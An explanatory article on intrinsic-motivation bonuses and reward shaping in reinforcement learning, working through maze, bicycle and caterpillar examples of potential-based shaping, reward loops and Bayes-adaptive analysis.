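# Intrinsic motivation as reward shaping: how curiosity bonuses can mislead reinforcement learning agents

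## What are intrinsic rewards and reward shaping?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots. In many tasks the reward comes rarely, or only at the end, and until then the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add artificial rewards during training. Rewarding steps that the designer already knows to be useful, such as getting closer to a goal, is usually called reward shaping. Rewards for novelty, surprise or new information, whatever the task, are called intrinsic rewards or intrinsic motivation.

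Both kinds of reward can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable. But because training pushes the agent towards the highest total reward, whether or not that matches what the designer intended, they can also prevent the agent from learning a task it would have learned without them.

### Reward, return and value in a small maze

Suppose a robot stands in a maze of square cells, and the one short route to the exit takes ten moves. The robot's current cell is its *state*. In each state it can take four *actions*, which are to move north, south, east or west. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. After every move the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 if the robot reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. This is the *extrinsic reward*, the real reward of the task, which the designer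 uses to judge the robot. Reaching the exit ends the attempt, or *episode*, and the robot starts again.

A robot that only added up its rewards would have no reason to hurry. The *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the exit earns a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it wastes two moves, the return falls to about 0.31. The *value* of a state is the return the robot can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy, the cell next to the exit has a value of 1, the cell before it 0.9, and the starting cell 0.39. A robot that knows these values can solve the maze by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

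Textbook treatments such as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) call this arrangement a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, the starting point and the discount factor. In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

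### Why random exploration fails

The robot has to learn the values from experience. At the start it has no experience, so it estimates every cell's value as zero. A common rule is to usually take the action it estimates to be best and occasionally take a random one. But before the first reward, no action looks better than any other, so the robot still wanders.

If each episode ends after ten moves, only one sequence of moves reaches the exit. By choosing randomly among four actions, the robot produces that sequence with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million episodes, on average, to get its first reward. If the exit is twenty moves away and each episode ends after twenty moves, the average rises to about 1.1 trillion episodes.

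The tight time limit makes this a harsh example. In a straight corridor with no time limit, the same robot would reach an exit ten cells away by chance after 220 moves on average, because it can undo its mistakes. The task becomes hard again when mistakes end the episode or send the agent back, as falling or hitting an enemy does in many video games. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard test problem, a chain of states, on which the training time for one common form of random exploration grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

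*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect in a larger maze. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional map of nine rooms, as in the game Doom, and earned a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. Each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learning algorithm scored 0%, and the same algorithm with a curiosity bonus scored 100%. At 350 steps, the standard algorithm never succeeded, while the version with the bonus reached a perfect score in two thirds of its runs (there were only three runs of each). Pathak and colleagues also replaced the bonus with random numbers at the shorter distance, and none of those agents found the vest. The extra reward therefore had to depend on what the agent encountered.

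### What the main kinds of bonus pay for

Any artificial reward that a designer adds to the extrinsic reward during training is a *pseudo-reward*; a positive one is a *bonus*. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual form:

r = e + β·i

Here e is the extrinsic reward, i is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on i. The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of this combined reward, called the *shaped return*. In the formulas below, s is the state before an action a, s′ is the state after it, and β, η and α are weights that the designer picks.

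The simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in state s′, the bonus is

β / √N(s′)

This bonus rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been. With β = 1, the first visit to a cell earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the square root is used because an agent's uncertainty about an action's results shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries. Some designers have used 1/N instead, which falls faster. The paper cites a proof that bonuses falling that fast cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little.

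Counting breaks down when the state is an image, since hardly any image occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derive a *pseudo-count* from a model that assigns a probability to each image. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the agent sees it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is

ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an image appeared once in the first ten frames, ρ is 1/10, and seeing it again makes ρ′ 2/11. The formula then returns 1, the true count. The formula is useful when the model treats similar images alike, because a new view of a familiar room then no longer counts as wholly new. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms in its first level and very few rewards. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms consistently.

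A second approach pays for failed predictions. The difficulty is to decide what the agent should predict. An agent that must predict every pixel will go on failing at the leaves of a tree in the wind, which have nothing to do with its task. The Curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues deals with this through three neural networks. An *encoder* turns each image into a short list of numbers, e(s). An *inverse model* takes the lists from before and after a move, and predicts which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action and has no incentive to keep the leaves. A *forward model* then takes e(s) and the action, and predicts the next list, ê(s′). The bonus is the size of its error:

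(η/2) · ‖ê(s′) − e(s′)‖²

A curiosity bonus based on prediction error rewards an agent for actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. The forward model that predicts these outcomes keeps training, so its error falls in familiar situations. But the error may stay high where outcomes are random, and the agent can get stuck there, a failure known as the "noisy TV" problem.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, chose a prediction problem whose answer contains no chance. They take a *target* network, set its weights at random and never change them. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the target's output f(s′) on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus is again the error:

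‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

This bonus rewards observations unlike those the agent has encountered before. The target network's output is arbitrary. The method relies on neural networks making smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, training the predictor on many zeros and varying numbers of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

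*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two practical weaknesses of the method: the result depends on how the designer initialises the random network, and the bonus disappears over time as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to fix a third, inconsistency in the size of the bonus, by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed.

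*Information gain* is more demanding. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible rules of its environment, p(θ | h), where h is everything it has experienced so far and θ stands for the rules. In Houthooft and colleagues' version the bonus measures how far the latest step has moved that distribution:

η · D_KL[ p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The agent receives the bonus for observations that change its beliefs about how its environment works. If the maze robot assigns equal probability to a door being locked or open, trying the door yields one bit of information, and trying it again yields none. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for large problems, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with a neural network that stores a range of plausible values for each weight.

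An *entropy bonus* looks only at the agent's own policy π:

−α · Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices over many actions. In Yuan's worked example, a policy that takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has an entropy of 1.28, and one that takes them equally often has an entropy of 1.39. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. The bonus does not depend on finding anything, so a robot that moves at random around its starting cell collects the full amount.

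*Empowerment* measures how much influence the agent has from where it stands. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write it as

I(s′; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

The first term measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how much uncertainty remains about which action it took once the result is known. The bonus rewards the agent for being in places where different actions have different, recognisable effects. For example, suppose the maze robot chooses its moves at random. At a crossroads, each of the four moves leads to a different cell, so empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the four moves hit a wall and have the same result, so empowerment is only about 0.81 bits.

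All the formulas so far reward variety, ignorance or influence. The last one points the other way. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, fit a probability model p to the states the agent has met during the current episode and pay it

log p(s′)

The reward is lower when the new state is less probable, so it penalizes surprise and encourages the agent to stay among familiar states. It suits environments that become disorderly on their own. In *Tetris*, the pieces pile up unless the player keeps clearing rows, and an agent that received only this reward learned to play. The reward also kept a simulated humanoid from falling over. Berseth and colleagues point out that in a quiet environment, an agent may earn a high reward trivially. The maze robot could do so by never leaving its cell.

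Designers have thus had good results both from rewarding agents for surprise and from penalizing them for it. This makes it hard to believe that any of these quantities is valuable in itself. Presumably each helps when it happens to correlate with the task's reward.

### How shaping and intrinsic motivation differ

In the narrow, classical sense, a shaping reward is a function F(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current transition. For example, a designer who knows where the exit is might give the maze robot an extra 0.1 for every step that brings it closer. The best-known variety, potential-based shaping, adds the discounted desirability of the new state minus the desirability of the old one. The original reward plus F is an ordinary reward function, so the robot's task is still an ordinary MDP.

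An intrinsic reward may depend on the full history, F(h), where h is the sequence of states, actions and rewards so far. Lidayan and colleagues note that the combined reward is then, in general, no longer a valid reward function for an MDP. In the maze, for example, a step into a certain side corridor on the way to the exit earns the same distance reward of 0.1 on every visit. The count bonus for that step falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth because the agent has been there before, even though the maze has not changed.

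The agent therefore has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) find the same drift in count bonuses, Curiosity and random network distillation, because the counts or the networks' weights change with every batch of experience. They compare it to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps, where an agent that sees only its position cannot do as well as one that also knows the time. They add the visit counts to the state, which makes the bonus a fixed function of the state again, though this greatly increases the number of states. Berseth and colleagues had done much the same for the surprise penalty by giving the policy the parameters of the probability model.

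The formal distinction does not quite match everyday usage, in which researchers tend to call general-purpose rewards "intrinsic motivation" and task-specific ones "shaping". Empowerment, for example, is as general as any bonus here, but in a maze with known walls, where the robot chooses its moves at random, its value in each cell is fixed, so a designer could write it down before training begins.

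Authors also use these terms differently. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) presents intrinsic rewards as an alternative to shaping the extrinsic reward by hand, while Yuan counts all intrinsic rewards as reward shaping.

A good argument for the broader usage is that both kinds of pseudo-reward enter the learning process by addition. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues estimate the extrinsic and intrinsic returns separately, but they then add the two estimates, and the agent acts on the sum. A reward for novelty therefore counts as much as a reward of the same size for progress. This is why a single theory might cover both kinds, and it is where Lidayan and colleagues start.

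Adding a curiosity bonus to the task reward does no harm as long as the two favor the same behavior, as they often do in video games. The large-scale curiosity study trained agents on prediction error alone, without extrinsic reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features from an inverse model, the agents collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The study's explanation is that game designers lay out levels so that new sights and points tend to come together. In some games, however, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than one that pressed buttons at random. Restoring the extrinsic reward does not necessarily solve this problem because, as Yuan warns, an added reward may change which policy is optimal.

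## When does extra reward change which behaviour is best?

The best-known case of an added reward changing the optimal policy is a bicycle that rode in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. A penalty for falling over was enough to teach it balance. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a popular article about the project, reports that this took about 500 falls on average.

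Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, so they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their explanation that the reward function actually rewarded this behaviour. On each lap, the agent earned reward during the half or so that it spent heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

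Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. Adding 3 to the reward for every other move to the right raises it to 2. Moving right and then back left now gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this without limit, so it can collect more than any finite reward at the goal.

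### A loop that pays better than the exit

With a discount factor below 1, even an endless loop has a finite value. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the maze robot is in the far cell, two steps from the exit. The near cell is one step from the exit. Reaching the exit earns the usual extrinsic reward of 1. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the robot closer to the exit, and nothing for steps away.

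If the robot walks straight out, it collects 1 on the first step and 1 on the second, which discounting reduces to 0.9:

1 + 0.9 = 1.9

The exit reward also comes on the second step and adds another 0.9, so the shaped return is 2.8. If the robot steps back and forth between the two cells for ever, it collects 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The policy that maximises the shaped return therefore never leaves the maze. Leaving would be better only if the exit reward were above about 3.74. With an exit reward of 10, the same bonus would do no harm, so the designer cannot tell whether the bonus is safe without knowing the size of the real reward and the length of the available loops.

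Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a bonus of this kind in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agents had to reach a goal in the opposite corner of a small grid by passing through the only gap in a wall or, in a second task, in a line of lava. The bonus equalled any reduction in the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. In the wall task, all ten agents trained without the bonus learned to reach the goal, but none of the ten trained with it did. Another ten agents trained with the bonus on the lava task, and none learned it. In the final tests, nearly every episode contained a loop. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn up to about 2.0 in discounted bonus, which is of the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

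### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus. Their solution starts with a *potential function* Φ, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is to be there. The designer may choose these numbers freely. The bonus for a step is then the discounted new potential minus the old one:

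F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the maze, let the far cell have a potential of −2, the near cell −1 and the exit 0. The possible steps now pay:

- far to near: 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1
- near to exit: 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1
- near to far: 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8

Walking straight out gives a return of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. One round trip between the cells gives 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and repeating it forever gives 0.38 / (1 − 0.81), which is also 2. The table shows the total returns, including the exit reward of 1.

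| Behaviour, starting in the far cell | Extrinsic return | Return with 1 per step closer | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 0.90 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| One round trip, then the exit | 0.73 | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.00 |
| Standing still for ever | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Each figure in the last column is the extrinsic return plus 2, so the four behaviours keep the same ranking. Under the one-sided bonus, the endless loop ranks first.

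The round trip still earns the robot a bonus of 0.38. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes potential-based shaping as a guarantee that no cycle yields a net benefit. Without discounting, that is exactly right, because the bonuses around every cycle sum to zero. With discounting and negative potentials, a cycle can yield a small positive bonus, but the robot gains nothing overall, because the delay reduces the value of its remaining bonus by the same amount. After one round trip, it is back in the far cell with a bonus of 2 still to collect, which is now worth only 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Adding the 0.38 it has already received gives the original 2.

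The same cancellation happens on any path. Write the states that the agent visits as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second term contains −γΦ(s₁). The potential of every later state likewise appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This is a *telescoping sum*, and after T steps only its two ends remain:

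γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as the agent takes more steps. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is 2 in the example and depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given starting state, so it cannot change which policy is best.

The proof that Klassen presents uses the optimal *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the best return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of this equation, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives an equation of the same form, with the shaped reward in place of the extrinsic one and Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't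 change which action is best.

The same identity holds for any policy, so one whose return is 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping. This matters because agents in large problems seldom find the exact optimum.

Any potential is safe in this sense, but some are more useful than others. Ng and colleagues suggest using the optimal value of each state where the designer can estimate it. In the example, those values are 0.9 in the far cell, 1 in the near cell and 0 at the exit. Each step towards the exit then has a combined reward of zero, including the final step, where a shaping reward of −1 cancels the exit reward of 1. Stepping back from the near cell gives a reward of −0.19, and standing still in the far cell gives −0.09. The robot no longer has to learn about distant consequences, because every mistake brings an immediate negative reward.

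A designer who knew these values exactly would not need to train the robot, but a rough estimate can still help. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal, and they based the potential on how many flags it had already collected. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), this helped the agent learn the task faster.

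Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried the potential-based form, with the same straight-line distances as their one-sided bonus. In the task with the wall, the agents reached the goal in 97% of the final test episodes, compared with none under the one-sided bonus. However, they did not learn detectably faster than agents without any bonus, so a safe potential does not necessarily help.

### Why any other form fails somewhere

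Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, reproduces. If a shaping function is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some extrinsic reward function, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it.

If a bonus is harmless in every possible environment, then all courses of action from a given state must collect the same total bonus. If two of them collected different totals, say 5 and 3, someone could build an environment where they were the only choices and the second earned 1 more extrinsic reward. The second would be better for the task, but the agent would prefer the first because its bonus is larger by 2.

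So there must be a single total for each state, B(s). The bonus for the first step plus the discounted total from the next state has to add up to it:

F(s, a, s′) + γB(s′) = B(s)

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = B(s) − γB(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −B(s). A bonus that is harmless everywhere must therefore have this form.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting how often an agent enters and leaves each state. After allowing for discounting, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, except for the state where it starts. Under potential-based shaping, it gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the potentials cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. With another kind of bonus, the designer would have to adjust the amounts to the particular environment's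 transition probabilities.

The converse restricts only designers who know nothing about the environment. In a given task, a bonus of another form may be safe, as the one-sided bonus is when the exit reward is 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set of reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies, which is larger than the set the converse allows. But designers usually add a bonus because they do not yet know how to solve the task, and checking whether the bonus belongs to the larger set requires much of the knowledge they lack.

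### What happens when the episode ends

According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the original theorem applies to tasks that go on forever or have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. In practice, most training uses episodes that stop at a goal or after a fixed number of steps. The sum of the bonuses then keeps its last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the state in which the episode stops after N steps. The agent can influence where and when the episode stops, so this term can change the optimal policy even though the bonus has the form the theorem requires.

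Grześ gives an example with two goals, both one step away. The first has an extrinsic reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has an extrinsic reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the current state has a potential of 0 and the discount factor is γ, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the good one. It will prefer the worthless goal whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers nearly always choose a γ far above that.

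The solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends. This applies even if the agent runs out of time there, but the same state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the bonus for the final step to zero. This does not work because the designer may have given the states just before the two goals equally misleading potentials. Ng and colleagues had excluded shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state, but this does not determine what potential to use for the step into that state.

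The rule can produce rewards that look wrong. Suppose the designer gives the far cell a potential of 1 and the near cell 2, while the exit keeps its required 0. The robot then receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for stepping into the near cell and −2 for stepping out of the maze, which outweighs the exit reward of 1. The discounted total of these extra rewards is 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. The extra rewards also total −1 if the robot stays inside for ever, so the penalty at the exit does not make staying more attractive.

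Grześ shows that in undiscounted tasks where every episode ends at a goal, the goals can have any potential as long as it is the same for all of them. Klassen's repaired version of the row of positions has potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 9 again at the goal. Moving right and then back left now gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. With discounting, a common positive potential at the end would favour shorter episodes and a negative one longer episodes, so zero is the safe choice.

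### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. Many algorithms keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct the relevant entry after each step. Wiewiora compared two such learners, one of which receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the extrinsic reward, but the designer adds Φ(s) to all its initial estimates for each state s. If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections.

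With the original potentials of −2 and −1, the first learner receives a shaping reward of 1.1 for stepping from the far cell to the near cell. If its estimates all start at zero, its error is 1.1 − 0, or 1.1. The second learner receives no reward for the same step, but its estimated return was −2, and it is now in a cell that it values at −1, or −0.9 after discounting. Its error is −0.9 − (−2), which is also 1.1.

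Wiewiora proves by induction that the two errors stay equal for the rest of training. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any learner that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values will behave identically in both cases. This covers the usual rules, including taking the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. The proof is for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates such a table, and Wiewiora extends the result to related methods, including the one Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

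A potential is thus a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. For small problems, Wiewiora recommends starting the value table with this guess and leaving the rewards unchanged. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and there is no table to fill in.

The equivalence also shows how a bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can slow learning. Suppose the second learner's first move in the far cell is into a wall. It stays where it is, and its error is 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2. Its estimate for that move rises above −2, while its estimates for the three untried moves stay at −2. If it always chose the move with the highest estimate, it would walk into the wall forever. If all its estimates had started at 2, the error would have been −0.2, and it would have tried a different move next.

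Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need exponential time in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. A designer can therefore satisfy the theorem and still choose a potential that makes the task much harder to learn.

### Why curiosity bonuses fall outside the theorem

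The classical theorem covers bonuses that assign one fixed number to each transition. It does not cover curiosity bonuses, which depend on the agent's history and change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, noting that the established guarantees hold for fixed signals, while novelty declines as the agent learns.

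Suppose the maze used the count bonus, 1/√N, instead of shaping. In the robot's first episode, going back and forth between the far and near cells for ever would earn a little over 5, while walking straight out would earn 2.8, including the exit reward. The count bonus is never negative, so returning doesn't cancel what the robot gained on the way out. After 10,000 visits to each cell, however, a step between them earns only about 0.01, and the endless loop is worth about 0.1. Leaving is then better, because the exit reward alone is worth 0.9 from the far cell.

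The theorem concerns whether the original task and a single altered version of it have the same optimal policies. With a count bonus, the altered task changes during training, so the loop is better than the exit at first and worse later.

A fading bonus may therefore do no lasting harm, though the classical theorem cannot guarantee this. A bonus that does not fade can keep the robot in the loop. Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, and Lidayan and colleagues extended it to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history.

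## In what sense is a curiosity bonus a form of reward shaping?

In the maze, the count bonus for entering a cell falls with every visit, so the robot's position alone doesn't determine it, but its full history does. Any history that ends with the robot entering a cell for the fourth time earns 0.5, whenever in training that happens. Lidayan and colleagues build on this by treating everything the agent has experienced as part of its state, along with its position. The first and fourth visits to a cell then lead to different states, and the bonus is an ordinary shaping reward, which depends only on the current transition.

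Creus Castanyer and colleagues did part of this by adding visit counts to the state. Using the full history covers many more bonuses. Given the random starting weights of the networks used by Curiosity and random network distillation, the history also determines their later weights, so the same argument applies to these methods.

The larger state also allows a learning algorithm to be treated as a policy. In the maze, a policy gives an action for each cell, and the algorithm revises that policy as experience comes in. But the algorithm follows a fixed rule. From a given history, Q-learning always computes the same table of estimates, which determines the robot's next move or the probability of each move. Q-learning is therefore a policy that assigns actions to histories and stays the same throughout training. A designer can ask how good this policy is and whether a bonus would improve it.

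### The learning problem as a decision process

The enlarged problem is a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP, an idea that goes back to work on adaptive control in the 1950s. It starts from a *prior*, p(M), which gives the probability of each environment M that the agent might face. For the maze robot, the prior could cover all the mazes that a certain program generates. As the agent gathers experience, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities:

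p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) · p(M)

Environments that made the history h likely become more probable, and the others less so. The BAMDP has the same parts as any MDP:

- Each state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩ of the agent's position and its history, which covers the whole of training, including earlier episodes.
- The actions and the discount factor are those of the original task.
- The reward for an action is its expected reward, averaged over p(M | h).
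- The probability of each next position and reward is also an average over p(M | h). The new history is the old one with the latest action, reward and position added.

Suppose a door is locked in half of the mazes. In any particular maze, the result of pushing it is fixed. In the BAMDP, the first push succeeds with probability 1/2 because the agent does not know which kind of maze it is in. That push reveals whether the door is locked, so the result of every later push is certain. The BAMDP therefore treats the agent's uncertainty about its environment as randomness in the outcomes of its actions, which an MDP can represent.

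An algorithm's expected return in the BAMDP equals the return it earns while learning in the original task, averaged over the environments in the prior. An algorithm is *Bayes-optimal* if no other has a higher average. This standard differs from judging only the final policy, because rewards the agent misses while still learning about its environment lower the average.

Solving a BAMDP exactly is practical only for small problems. The history grows with every step, so the agent never returns to the same state, and the number of possible histories soon becomes enormous. For a domain such as Atari games, nobody can write down the prior. Lidayan and colleagues therefore use the BAMDP as a standard to compare practical learners against.

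### A caterpillar that should look at the bush

Their main example is small enough to solve by hand. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where every bite gives a reward of 21. A bush is one step away, and each trip between the two plants gives a reward of −5. A bite at the bush gives a reward of 150 in 10% of environments, and the bush is empty in the rest. The caterpillar knows these probabilities, but it can find out which environment it is in only by biting the bush. The discount factor is 0.95.

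If the caterpillar stays on the weed for ever, its return is

21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420

Alternatively, it can go to the bush, take a bite, and then stay if it finds food or go back if it doesn't. The expected return is

−5 + 0.95 × [0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420)] ≈ 600

The first part of the bracket is the 10% chance of eating at the bush for ever, which is worth 3,000. The second is the 90% chance of an empty bite, a walk back and a late start on the weed, which together are worth about 374. The trip lowers the caterpillar's return from 420 to about 351 in nine environments out of ten, but raises it to 2,845 in the tenth. That gain more than makes up for the losses, so a Bayes-optimal caterpillar checks the bush.

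The caterpillar would not check the bush if it cared less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying on the weed is worth 105 and checking the bush only about 100, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays even in environments where the bush is full of food. Bayes-optimal exploration can thus leave an agent with a suboptimal policy for its actual environment, because the agent explores only as far as it expects exploration to increase its discounted return.

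### Planning as if nothing more will be learned

A *certainty-equivalent* learner updates its beliefs after every step, but it plans as if they will never change again. At each step, it chooses the policy π with the highest value under its present beliefs:

max over π of E[V^π(s)]

Here V^π(s) is the value of the current position under π, and the average is over the environments that the learner now considers possible. The policies it compares are rules in the ordinary sense, which give an action for each position. From the weed, with the correct prior, they have the values in the first three rows of this table:

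| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Eat at the weed for ever | 420 |
| Go to the bush and eat there for ever, food or no food | 280 |
| Walk back and forth without eating | −100 |
| Go to the bush, take a bite, and return if it is empty | 600 |

The last plan is missing from the learner's list. "Return if it is empty" depends on what the caterpillar has found, whereas a rule based on position alone must give the same action at the bush in both environments. The only way to eat at the bush under such a rule is to commit to it:

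−5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 150/0.05 = 280

This is less than 420, so the certainty-equivalent caterpillar stays on the weed. Eating there gives it no new information, so it makes the same choice at every later step and never checks the bush. Its beliefs about the bush are correct throughout, but it plans without considering that it could leave an empty bush. That option accounts for the entire difference between 280 and 600.

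The caterpillar makes the same error even if it starts on the bush. It estimates that leaving at once is worth 394 and that taking one bite and then leaving is worth 15 + 0.95 × 394, or about 389, so it leaves without tasting anything. The true value of the bite is 637. (Lidayan and colleagues give 369 instead of 389, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

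Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, make roughly this mistake, but their claim is an idealisation. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in small steps, the claim assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy under its current estimates before every new action. Designers usually make their agents take some random actions, which would eventually lead the caterpillar to bite the bush. A learner's beliefs may also be wrong in a helpful way. For example, a Q-learner whose table starts with very high values will try the bush because it overrates everything it has not yet tried.

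### Where the regret comes from

The *regret* of a learner is the difference between the Bayes-optimal return and its own. Lidayan and colleagues show how to trace it to individual choices. Write x for the enlarged state ⟨s, h⟩. V\*(x) is the best expected return from x, and Q\*(x, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a now and acts Bayes-optimally ever after. The learner itself has only an estimate, Q̂(x, a), and takes the action a for which this estimate is highest. Its regret is then

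regret = E[ Σ γᵗ · ( V\*(xₜ) − Q\*(xₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The learner incurs a loss at each step where its estimates lead it to choose a worse action than the best one available. Its regret is the discounted sum of these losses over the states it visits.

The proof uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping. On average, Q\*(xₜ, aₜ) equals the next reward plus γ times V\* in the next state. The later values of V\* therefore cancel, which leaves V\* at the start minus the learner's return. Kakade and Langford proved the general result for MDPs in 2002, and Lidayan and colleagues apply it to the BAMDP.

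For the certainty-equivalent caterpillar, V\* on the weed is 600. Taking one more bite before going to the bush is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600, or 591, so each bite at the weed loses 9. As the caterpillar learns nothing, it incurs the same loss at every step:

9 / (1 − 0.95) = 180

This is the difference between 600 and 420.

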